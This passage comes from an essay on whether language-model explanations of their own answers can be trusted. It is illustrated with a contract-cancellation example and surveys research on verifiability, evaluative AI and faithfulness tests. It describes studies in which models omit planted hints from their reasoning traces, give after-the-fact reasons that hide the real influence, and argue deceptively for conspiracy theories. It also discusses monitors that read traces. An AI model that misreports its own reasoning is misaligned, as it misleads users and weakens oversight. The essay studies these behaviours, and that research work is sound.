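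Newer language models can handle more of the conversation. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's dialogue components with one language model that chooses which function to run and writes the reply, but kept the underlying calculations the same. Thirty people without specialist training answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new version and 59.0% with the original.

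This flexibility means the replies no longer come from templates, so they can misreport the function output they are based on. To test the replies, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the correct function output for each of 71 questions by hand and judged whether the reply preserved it. In the two sets of questions, 93.6% and 91.5% of the replies did. The researchers stress that this test doesn't check whether the underlying calculations explain the classifier correctly.

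### A language model asked about itself

When the manager asks her assistant why it relied on clause 9, the assistant normally doesn't change the input, rerun the model or measure the effect. Its reply is more predicted text, as Sarkar pointed out, but it can look just like a reply from TalkToModel because both name a factor and describe it as important.

The difference is clearest with a "what if" question. Suppose the manager asks whether the assistant would have given the same answer without the amendment in the file. A system built like TalkToModel would delete the amendment, ask the assistant the original question again and report the new answer. An ordinary assistant would write a sentence about what it would have said, without running that test.

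If the answer stayed the same after the deletion, the manager would have reason to suspect that the amendment had not affected it. She would need to run the test several times, because a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. She would also learn only what the answer depended on, so someone would still have to read the amendment to find out whether the company can cancel.

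Some systems mix computed and generated answers. *LLMCheckup* (2024) lets people chat with a language model about its behaviour. The model translates some requests into operations for interpretability tools, such as scoring the importance of each word or word fragment in the input. If the user asks for a rationale, however, the model generates one itself. SimXAI's language model likewise generates an answer without calling a function when it determines that none is needed. Users may find it hard to tell which replies were computed unless the interface labels them.

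Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using language models to put computed explanations into plain language, among other uses. Because a model can leave out or invent causes when it does this, they also recommend restricted prompts, a fixed output format and a step that verifies the text.

There may be a middle case, in which a model has learned to report on its own processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict, for example, what would happen if someone altered their internal activations. A model's predictions about itself were more accurate than other models' predictions about it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes that this is introspection, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to read them. The accuracy of the reports matters more to a user than whether they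 count as introspection. But these models were specially trained, so the result doesn't show how far to believe an ordinary assistant that gives reasons for its answer.

### Asking about the amendment

The conversation view doesn't depend entirely on self-knowledge, because many useful follow-up questions are about the task. Suppose the manager asks, "Does any amendment change clause 9?" This directs the assistant to the part of the file it had overlooked. It may find the amendment, quote the sentence that replaced the clause and withdraw its answer. The manager has then learned what she needed and can check the quotation against the file, even though the assistant hasn't told her how it made the mistake.

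The same question can also produce a misleading reply. The assistant may say, "No. The amendment at the back only updates the prices. Clause 9 still applies, so a notice before 1 June is valid." This reply states as fact what was only a guess in the assistant's reasoning trace. The manager may take it as confirmation, even though the assistant's original answer was part of the input for the reply.

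She can lower this risk by asking for things that are easy to check, such as a list of all the amendments with the exact words of any sentence about ending the contract. *Explainable AI Reloaded* similarly suggests that a system break a question into narrower ones whose answers the user can verify. It reports that challenging a model with such questions has helped people judge whether to trust its answer. If the model gave the wrong number of amendments, the manager would have reason not to rely on the rest of what it said. Correct replies would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the company can cancel.

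### Reliable answers and users who ask

Conversation can answer the objections only if the replies to follow-up questions are reliable. Users have some reason to believe a reply if it is supported by a calculation on the model or a quotation they can look up, but fluency is no reason to believe it.

Kim and colleagues accept that their approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour. When the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive, they prefer methods that inspect its internals. But they think long questioning can help even then, because a model that misleads people has more chances to contradict itself.

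Conversation also makes explanations harder to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the user's questions become part of the explanation, so the result depends on how the conversation went. Two managers with the same file could get different explanations of the same answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which other people could examine. That would create a shared record, but the summary could repeat any error that went uncorrected in the conversation.

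Users also have to ask questions, and Hoffman and colleagues warn developers not to assume that people will engage with explanation tools at all. In the user studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI, the researchers supplied the questions. The studies therefore show that people can get correct answers once they know what to find out, but not whether they would ask on their own.

Knowing what to find out may be the harder part. The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed rarely noticed that an explanation lacked information they wanted, and filled the gap with an assumption. The manager could easily do the same, because the assistant has cited a real clause and a date that hasn't passed. An assistant that offers clarifications without being asked, as Kim and colleagues propose, would help her only if it recognised that the amendment mattered, but this one assumed that the amendment was about prices.

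## The case for treating an explanation as an argument to check

The manager needs to know whether the company can cancel, and she could find out by reading the amendment, without knowing how the assistant arrived at clause 9. According to the third view, a model's self-explanation is useful if it helps the user test the answer, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

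Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. They measure success by complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

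The check has limits even in the maze, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no valid path exists. The explanation also has to fit the question. If the user wants to know which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them won't help much, and Fok and Weld expect she would need the shortest path to each. Similarly, a quotation from clause 9 shows the manager what the clause says, but she also needs to know whether anything later in the file replaced it.

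The same form of explanation can be easy to check in one task and useless in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted biography, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest of the review, which may describe the film as terrible.

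Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people with the AI's help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 did not show complementary performance, and three showed it even without explanations. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

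They also give an example of how much checking can add. Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$, a person working alone is right with probability $h$, and the explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those answers and solves the other problems herself, so her accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

Even a poor AI helps slightly if its answers are easy to check. With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, someone who scores 80% alone would reach 82%, and someone who scores 50% alone would reach 55%. The result still depends heavily on the person's own ability, because finding an error doesn't supply the right answer.

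### The effort of checking

People also have to be willing to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. A person weighs the effort and benefit of accepting the AI's answer, doing the task alone, or using the explanation to check the answer. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as the task itself, the explanation won't reduce over-reliance much. They suggest this is why explanations didn't reduce over-reliance in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where the reviews were easy to judge without help and the LSAT arguments were hard to follow.

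They tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. The explanation was the AI's path through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- On small and medium mazes, a highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance.
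- When the explanation was a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path. The written directions worked no better than showing the AI's answer alone.
- One version coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people did.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
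- People gave up more pay to get a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results support the idea that the effort of checking affects whether people do it. However, the maze game had little at stake, and its explanations always contained a visible mistake when the answer was wrong. A language model's explanation may be wrong without containing one. The assistant's paragraph describes clause 9 accurately, so it gives the manager nothing comparable to the wall in the maze to notice.

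### When a check is worth making

The cost account suggests a simple rule. A user should check an answer when

$$c < p \times d \times L$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and $L$ is the loss she would avoid. The product $p \times d$ is the chance of catching an error.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is wrong, and that an invalid notice would cost the company $20,000. Reading the amendment would take $40 worth of her time and would reveal an existing error 80% of the time. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $20,000, or $1,600, which is more than $40, so she should read the amendment.

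Hiring a lawyer who would catch 95% of errors for $1,500 also passes the test, since the review is worth $1,900. But if the manager reads the amendment first and finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls to about 2%. The lawyer's review is then worth only about $400, which is less than its price, so the manager can reasonably skip it.

Explanations affect this calculation by changing which checks are easy. The assistant's explanation makes it very easy to open the file and confirm that clause 9 gives a June date. But the clause does give that date, so this check can't reveal the error. She could instead ask for the list of amendments, which would make a much more useful check easy.

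An explanation can also change the manager's estimate of $p$ without changing the real chance of an error. If a fluent paragraph convinces her that the assistant has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, reading the amendment seems worth just $16. That is less than the $40 of her time it would take, so she sends the notice without reading it.

Long proposals take more effort to check. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) cites research in which users struggled with suggestions that were too large or too hard to verify, and argues that an assistant should consider the user's effort when deciding what to propose. In the manager's case, the assistant could ask her to confirm that clause 9 still applies before giving her a plan with several steps that depend on it.

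The rule also affects what counts as a mistake. Researchers usually call it over-reliance whenever a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI. Fok and Weld object that this judges people by information they didn't have. They prefer to ask whether the person could have expected the AI to do better than she would. By that standard, a manager who read the amendment carefully and skipped the lawyer may have decided well even if the notice turns out to be invalid.

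### Evidence for and against the user's own ideas

In all of these examples, the AI gives its answer before the user checks it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who co-wrote the critics' twelve principles, thinks this order is part of the problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that people fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it, and that an explanation of why it is right gives them little help with the alternatives.

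Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

Miller calls software that works like Prudence *evaluative AI*. It may narrow down the options but doesn't necessarily recommend one. The user chooses a hypothesis, the software presents evidence for and against it, and she can examine others before she decides. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the software highlights three likely ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric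 shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

The design draws on Klein's research, which found that people often use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cites a study of doctors training in anaesthesiology. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

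Ordinary explainable AI helps a doctor judge whether the system's reasoning is sound, whereas evaluative AI helps her judge what is wrong with the patient. In the slides for a later talk, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller equates decision support with verification, a position close to Fok and Weld's.

In the contract example, the manager might enter the hypothesis that the company can cancel by 1 June. The software would list clause 9 as evidence in favour and the amendment as evidence against. This would work only if the software found the amendment and read it correctly. A language model that guessed the amendment was about prices could leave it out.

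Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave people time to explore. He concedes that users may ignore the evidence, as they have ignored explanations, and that the method probably demands more mental effort.

Experiments have given mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against hypotheses than when they saw a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. People shown the evidence also relied less on the AI, but they rejected its correct answers slightly more often than people shown a recommendation.

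Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. They found no difference in accuracy between the groups, but people who explored the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

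The groups did differ in how much evidence they required before they said that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here $c$ is the threshold (not the cost of a check), $H$ is the share of real themes that a person found, and $F$ is the share of absent themes that she wrongly reported. $Z$ converts a share into a score on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means the person requires less evidence.

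A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with people working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. But people working alone were very cautious, so a lower threshold might also have corrected some of that caution. Whether the change is harmful depends on whether false alarms are worse than misses. They would be worse in the forensic work that inspired the task, where a false alarm could lead to a false accusation.

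### Model explanations and retrieved passages

A language model's explanation is only one source of help with checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared it with the source material. They recruited 80 people online and gave each of them 20 claims to judge, half true and half false. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had written them to fool readers. Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 16:

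1. One group saw only the claims.
2. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia.
3. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. ChatGPT had received the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.
4. A fourth saw a two-sided explanation from ChatGPT, without a verdict.
5. The last group saw the paragraphs together with the ordinary explanation.

People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. The paragraphs raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%. Judging a claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs.

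Explanations look helpful in these averages, but the result depended on whether ChatGPT was right. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, and it uses the same division for the groups that didn't see that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
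| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The two-sided explanation raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT got right. If these percentages held for other models, two-sided explanations would produce more correct judgements overall only with a model that was right less than about 60% of the time. They could still be better for someone who loses much more by accepting a false claim than by rejecting a true one. Palod and colleagues also tested two-sided explanations in 2026, with a newer model.

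People often judged the two sides by which one was more convincing rather than by checking them. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking, and its argument against gave the correct one, fifth. Readers who knew nothing about baseball had no way to tell which ranking was right.

When people with only the ordinary explanation did catch an error, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted its own verdict. In one case, the verdict was that a claim was false, but the facts in the explanation supported the claim. Checking for contradictions takes little effort, but it misses any error that is consistent with the rest of the text.

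People who had both the paragraphs and the explanation could check one against the other, and they took slightly longer than people who had only the paragraphs. But they did no better overall, and when ChatGPT was wrong they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people with the paragraphs alone. Each group had 16 people, so that difference may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that people who are given sources beside an explanation won't necessarily use them to test it.

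Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a more accurate model would mislead people less often. The check was also fairly difficult, because people had to search ten long paragraphs. An explanation that quoted and linked to the one deciding sentence would be easier to check, more like the highlighted path in the maze.

### Can people act on an unfaithful explanation?

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply this view to language models. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and of questionable faithfulness, but potentially highly *actionable*, meaning they can help people make informed decisions and act on them. They want decision-makers to treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate critically. An AI medical assistant, for instance, could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, much as Miller proposes.

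They also suggest using different models as advocates for different positions. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the hypotheses and evidence. Both are position papers, and neither tests whether these approaches help people make better decisions.

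Herrewijnen and colleagues say people should treat self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. This is in tension with their statements that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. They consider existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for language models, so if every use of a self-explanation required it to be faithful, people would rarely know when they could safely act on one.

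The contract example suggests that the requirement is too strong. Suppose the assistant correctly says that the company can't cancel and quotes the sentence in the amendment that removed the right. Suppose also that it really produced this answer because most contracts of this type can't be cancelled early. The explanation is unfaithful, but the manager can read the quoted sentence in the file and safely act on it.

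Fok and Weld reach the same conclusion for single decisions. They point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards, and that the justification can still be a good proof. A faithful explanation may be impossible to use. The full list of weights in a large statistical model accurately describes how it reached a decision, but nobody could check the decision by reading it.

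Faithfulness matters more when the user relies on a statement about what the model did. Suppose the assistant tells the manager, "I read every amendment, and none of them changes clause 9." She can confirm this only by reading all the amendments herself. Otherwise, she has to trust that the assistant read them. If it read only the first page of each, she has lost her main reason to believe the answer.

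Faithfulness also matters to people who want to predict how a model will behave in other cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues want self-explanations to help developers, regulators and affected users audit and contest automated decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's age learns little from a good argument for rejecting the loan. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore wants explanations to be faithful to the model as well as understandable and useful to people.

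So the two statements are compatible if they apply to different uses. A user can act on an unfaithful explanation when she can check its argument independently, but not when she relies on it for an account of what the model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't draw this distinction, and a single paragraph from an assistant often contains both an argument and such an account.

### Users who cannot check

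The argument view helps least when the user cannot check the answer, which is often when she most needs help. A contract lawyer could test the claim about clause 9 in a few minutes, but she needs the assistant less. The manager can read the amendment but may not know whether a court would enforce it.

Fok and Weld believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Sometimes nobody can verify the answer in time. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant can't check a prediction that the defendant will commit another crime. Other answers can be checked only by someone who knows what a correct one looks like. Some participants in Si and colleagues' study wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and so just trusted ChatGPT.

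A user in this position may only be able to judge how convincing the argument is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. But arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to mislead, so the experiment shows what persuasive text can do but not how often this happens.

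A user who can't check an explanation herself can pay someone who can, but this makes checking more expensive. She can also go by how often the assistant has been right on similar questions. This may be sensible if the assistant's record is better than her own, but it doesn't help her identify the wrong answers.

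## Whether the explanations report what produced the answer

A user who can't check an answer may have to go by what the assistant tells her about its own work. If it claims to have read every amendment, the manager needs to know whether that is true. Researchers have a similar problem. A model's answer comes out of billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody has a record of the real reason to hold the explanation against. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, in three main ways:

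- They plant something in the input that changes the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it.
- They alter the reasoning trace, and check whether the answer changes.
- They check whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

In the contract example, a researcher using the first method might add the sentence "Our lawyer thinks we can cancel" and check whether the explanation cites it as a reason for the answer. With the second, she might rewrite the line in the trace containing the guess that the amendment is about prices. With the third, she would ask a reader of the explanation to predict the assistant's answer for a file without the amendment, and then run the assistant on that file.

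### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues made the first method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning. The models wrote out steps because they were prompted to.

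Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they found that models left the hint out of their reasoning traces even when it had determined the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes from results like these that reasoning traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

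Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test before disputing what it means. They first recorded a model's ordinary answer to a question, say B. They then added a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, an option picked at random from the others. If the model switched to D, they checked whether its trace mentioned the professor. Two other kinds of hint put the suggested answer in the question's metadata or marked it with black squares. Across three small models and three sets of questions, when a model switched to the suggested answer, its trace omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the traces omitted it when the hint was metadata or black squares.

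Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model performs many computations in parallel, and a few sentences can't include all of them. They gave each model more chances, by sampling many traces per question and calculating the probability that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled traces that followed the hint, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned it. With 16 traces and the professor's hint, the probability came close to 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other hints, extra traces made little difference.

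The 90% figure is less reassuring for the manager, who reads only one trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 independent traces would do so about 89% of the time, but the one she reads would still have only a 13% chance. Some omissions are harmless to her, such as the step of looking up today's date. But if the trace omits that the June deadline came from her own question, it misleads her, whether we call it incomplete or unfaithful.

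Zaman and Srivastava's stronger finding is that a hint can act partly through a trace that never mentions it. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for D, which then helps produce the answer D. In that case, the trace is part of the process that produced the answer, but it leaves out the opinion that started that process.

### Tasks that need the trace

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so it has little need to mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests hints that are too complicated for that. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics questions they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were themselves puzzles, such as an email saying that the target number was four more than the solution to a brainteaser.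 A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed a reasoning trace to use the clue. Only three traces plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue, and METR suspects it may have mislabelled those three.

This result uses a looser definition of faithfulness than the earlier tests. A trace passes if it shows every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. In METR's example, a trace that does the clue's arithmetic but attributes it to a dream would pass. When METR required traces to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful, even with complicated clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

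The looser definition suits METR's purpose of letting developers detect what a model is doing. A second model that read the traces without seeing the clues recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. Developers can't assume that traces will stay this informative, since OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

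The finding is somewhat reassuring for the manager about long calculations, such as adding up penalties across several clauses. It is less reassuring about the error in her case. Guessing that an amendment is about prices takes no calculation, so the model could make that guess without writing it down.

### Text inserted into the trace

The second method gives researchers more control. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of 50 requests, they identified an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, written as if by the model, that gave a reason to leave that item out. The reason was either hostile (Einstein is a human and I hate humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific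 groups have misused his name). Running each request 100 times for each of the three models and three conditions gave 45,000 samples.

The researchers then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned the item. Another language model judged whether the reply acknowledged the inserted reason, and human annotators largely agreed with its judgements.

| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Hostile reason acknowledged | Plausible reason acknowledged |
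|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first three columns of figures show that the trace affects the answer. The last two show that an explanation written afterwards often omits this influence. For example, when the inserted sentence had caused models to drop Einstein, their explanations gave a variety of scientific fields as the reason.

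The hostile reason is an ambiguous test, because developers train models not to produce hateful text and a model may avoid repeating it for that reason. The plausible reason is a fairer test, and the models acknowledged it in about 40% of replies on average. That figure may be slightly too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every altered run, so they seem to have asked R1 why it omitted items that were still on its list. Such misplaced questions can't explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which usually dropped the item and rarely acknowledged why.

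The experiment separates a model's trace from the reason it gives afterwards, which users may confuse. The trace contained the sentence about Einstein, but someone who asked for a reason afterwards would usually have received a different explanation. Hao and colleagues had to leave out closed models because their developers withhold the traces, so users of those products can't compare the two either.

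### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, the trace can't describe how the model reached it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by interrupting models after each sentence of the trace and forcing them to answer immediately. The forced answers show when the model's answer last changed.

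Averaged over four kinds of task, the answer of a small model, Qwen3-4B, changed in only 32% of queries. The model generated an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the last change. Results varied widely by task. When the researchers ignored brief flips, the answer never changed in 98.8% of queries that asked the model to choose a software tool, 67% of multiple-choice questions, and 23.5% of mathematics questions with a numerical answer.

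The tool result suggests that an assistant carrying out a task may have chosen its next action before writing any of the reasoning that seems to lead to it. The mathematics result fits METR's finding that models rely on the trace when they can't do the work without it.

Even after its answer stops changing, a model may use the remaining text to check it, as an accountant might add a column a second time to check the total. But Datta and colleagues found that they could often stop Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens early while losing less than 2% in accuracy.

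Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used a similar technique and got a more favourable result. They cut traces off at each tenth of their length, gave the partial trace back to the model and recorded its answer. Compared with no trace, the full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. They then replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

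- Random tokens changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points.
- A trace from a different question changed it by between −18 and +3 points.
- The tokens of the real trace in random order raised it by between 0 and 11 points.

So most of the benefit came from the trace's question-specific content. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, but Datta and colleagues reduced each question to four options, while Ballon and colleagues allowed up to ten and added a set of very difficult science questions. A model is more likely to produce the correct answer immediately when the question is easier.

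Other experiments show that text can be useful without accurately describing how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study in which between 30% and 60% of the steps in traces for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. In another study, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. He compares the text to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Irrelevant text didn't help the models that Ballon and colleagues tested, which counts against the strongest version of that comparison. But they too say that a trace can improve an answer without being a faithful explanation of it.

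### Predicting the model's other answers

The third method provides the strongest evidence in favour of model self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision. Suppose two patients differ only in age, and a model judges that the first has heart disease and the second doesn't. A faithful explanation of the first judgement should mention age, and a reader who knows that age mattered can predict the second judgement.

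They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as readers. Each saw the model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

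$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $A$ is the readers' accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 0.3.

Every model's explanations helped readers make better predictions. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' wrong predictions. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. The results varied widely by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

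For between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

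Mayne and colleagues also tested whether these explanations draw on something only the model could know. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (a Claude model in place of a GPT-5 model, for instance). The original explanations consistently scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes kept about nine-tenths of the predictive value, so most of what a reader learns from a model's explanation seems to be what any capable model would say in defence of the same answer.

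The setting was also favourable, because the models chose between two answers from a short list of features and had no obvious incentive to mislead. A contract with an overlooked amendment is harder to reduce to such a list. A related test in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) could be easier to apply to documents. The model proposes a small edit to the input that would change its answer, and is then run on the edited input to see whether the answer changes.

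### Training models to report better

If explanations are unfaithful because training doesn't reward faithfulness, developers might be able to correct this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used the hint test to produce training data. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results.

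Before training, 8.9% of the model's predictions were exactly right. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. After training, 83.4% of its predictions were exactly right. A different model given the same training reached 58.1%.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar but smaller gains. The researchers trained models on constructed explanations that matched the models' own predictions. For the larger models, this raised faithfulness scores by 0.09 to 0.29 points across three styles of explanation. Training on the correct answers to the tasks made little difference or lowered the scores, so the gains didn't come simply from getting better at the tasks.

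*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that after such training, a model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the original model's behaviour, which the training data described. The explanations in the training data could have become outdated, because they stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed as it learned.

These results weaken Sarkar's argument that a model has no usable information about its own processing, but they don't yet help the manager. The trained models answered narrow questions, and researchers could check the answers because they had run the altered inputs. To check a claim like "I relied on clause 9", someone would have to run the model again with clause 9 altered.

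### Doubts about the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues question whether any of these scores mean what they seem to. Most tests change an input and compare the outputs, and the researchers give three reasons why this method is unreliable with language models.

The first is that outputs vary from run to run, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to what the researcher changed. This is a serious problem for tests that run each input once. Hao and colleagues largely avoided it by running each request 100 times. Mayne and colleagues used single runs but estimated the effect for two models. For one of them, random variation would have limited even a perfect reader to 78%, but the actual score was 36%, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

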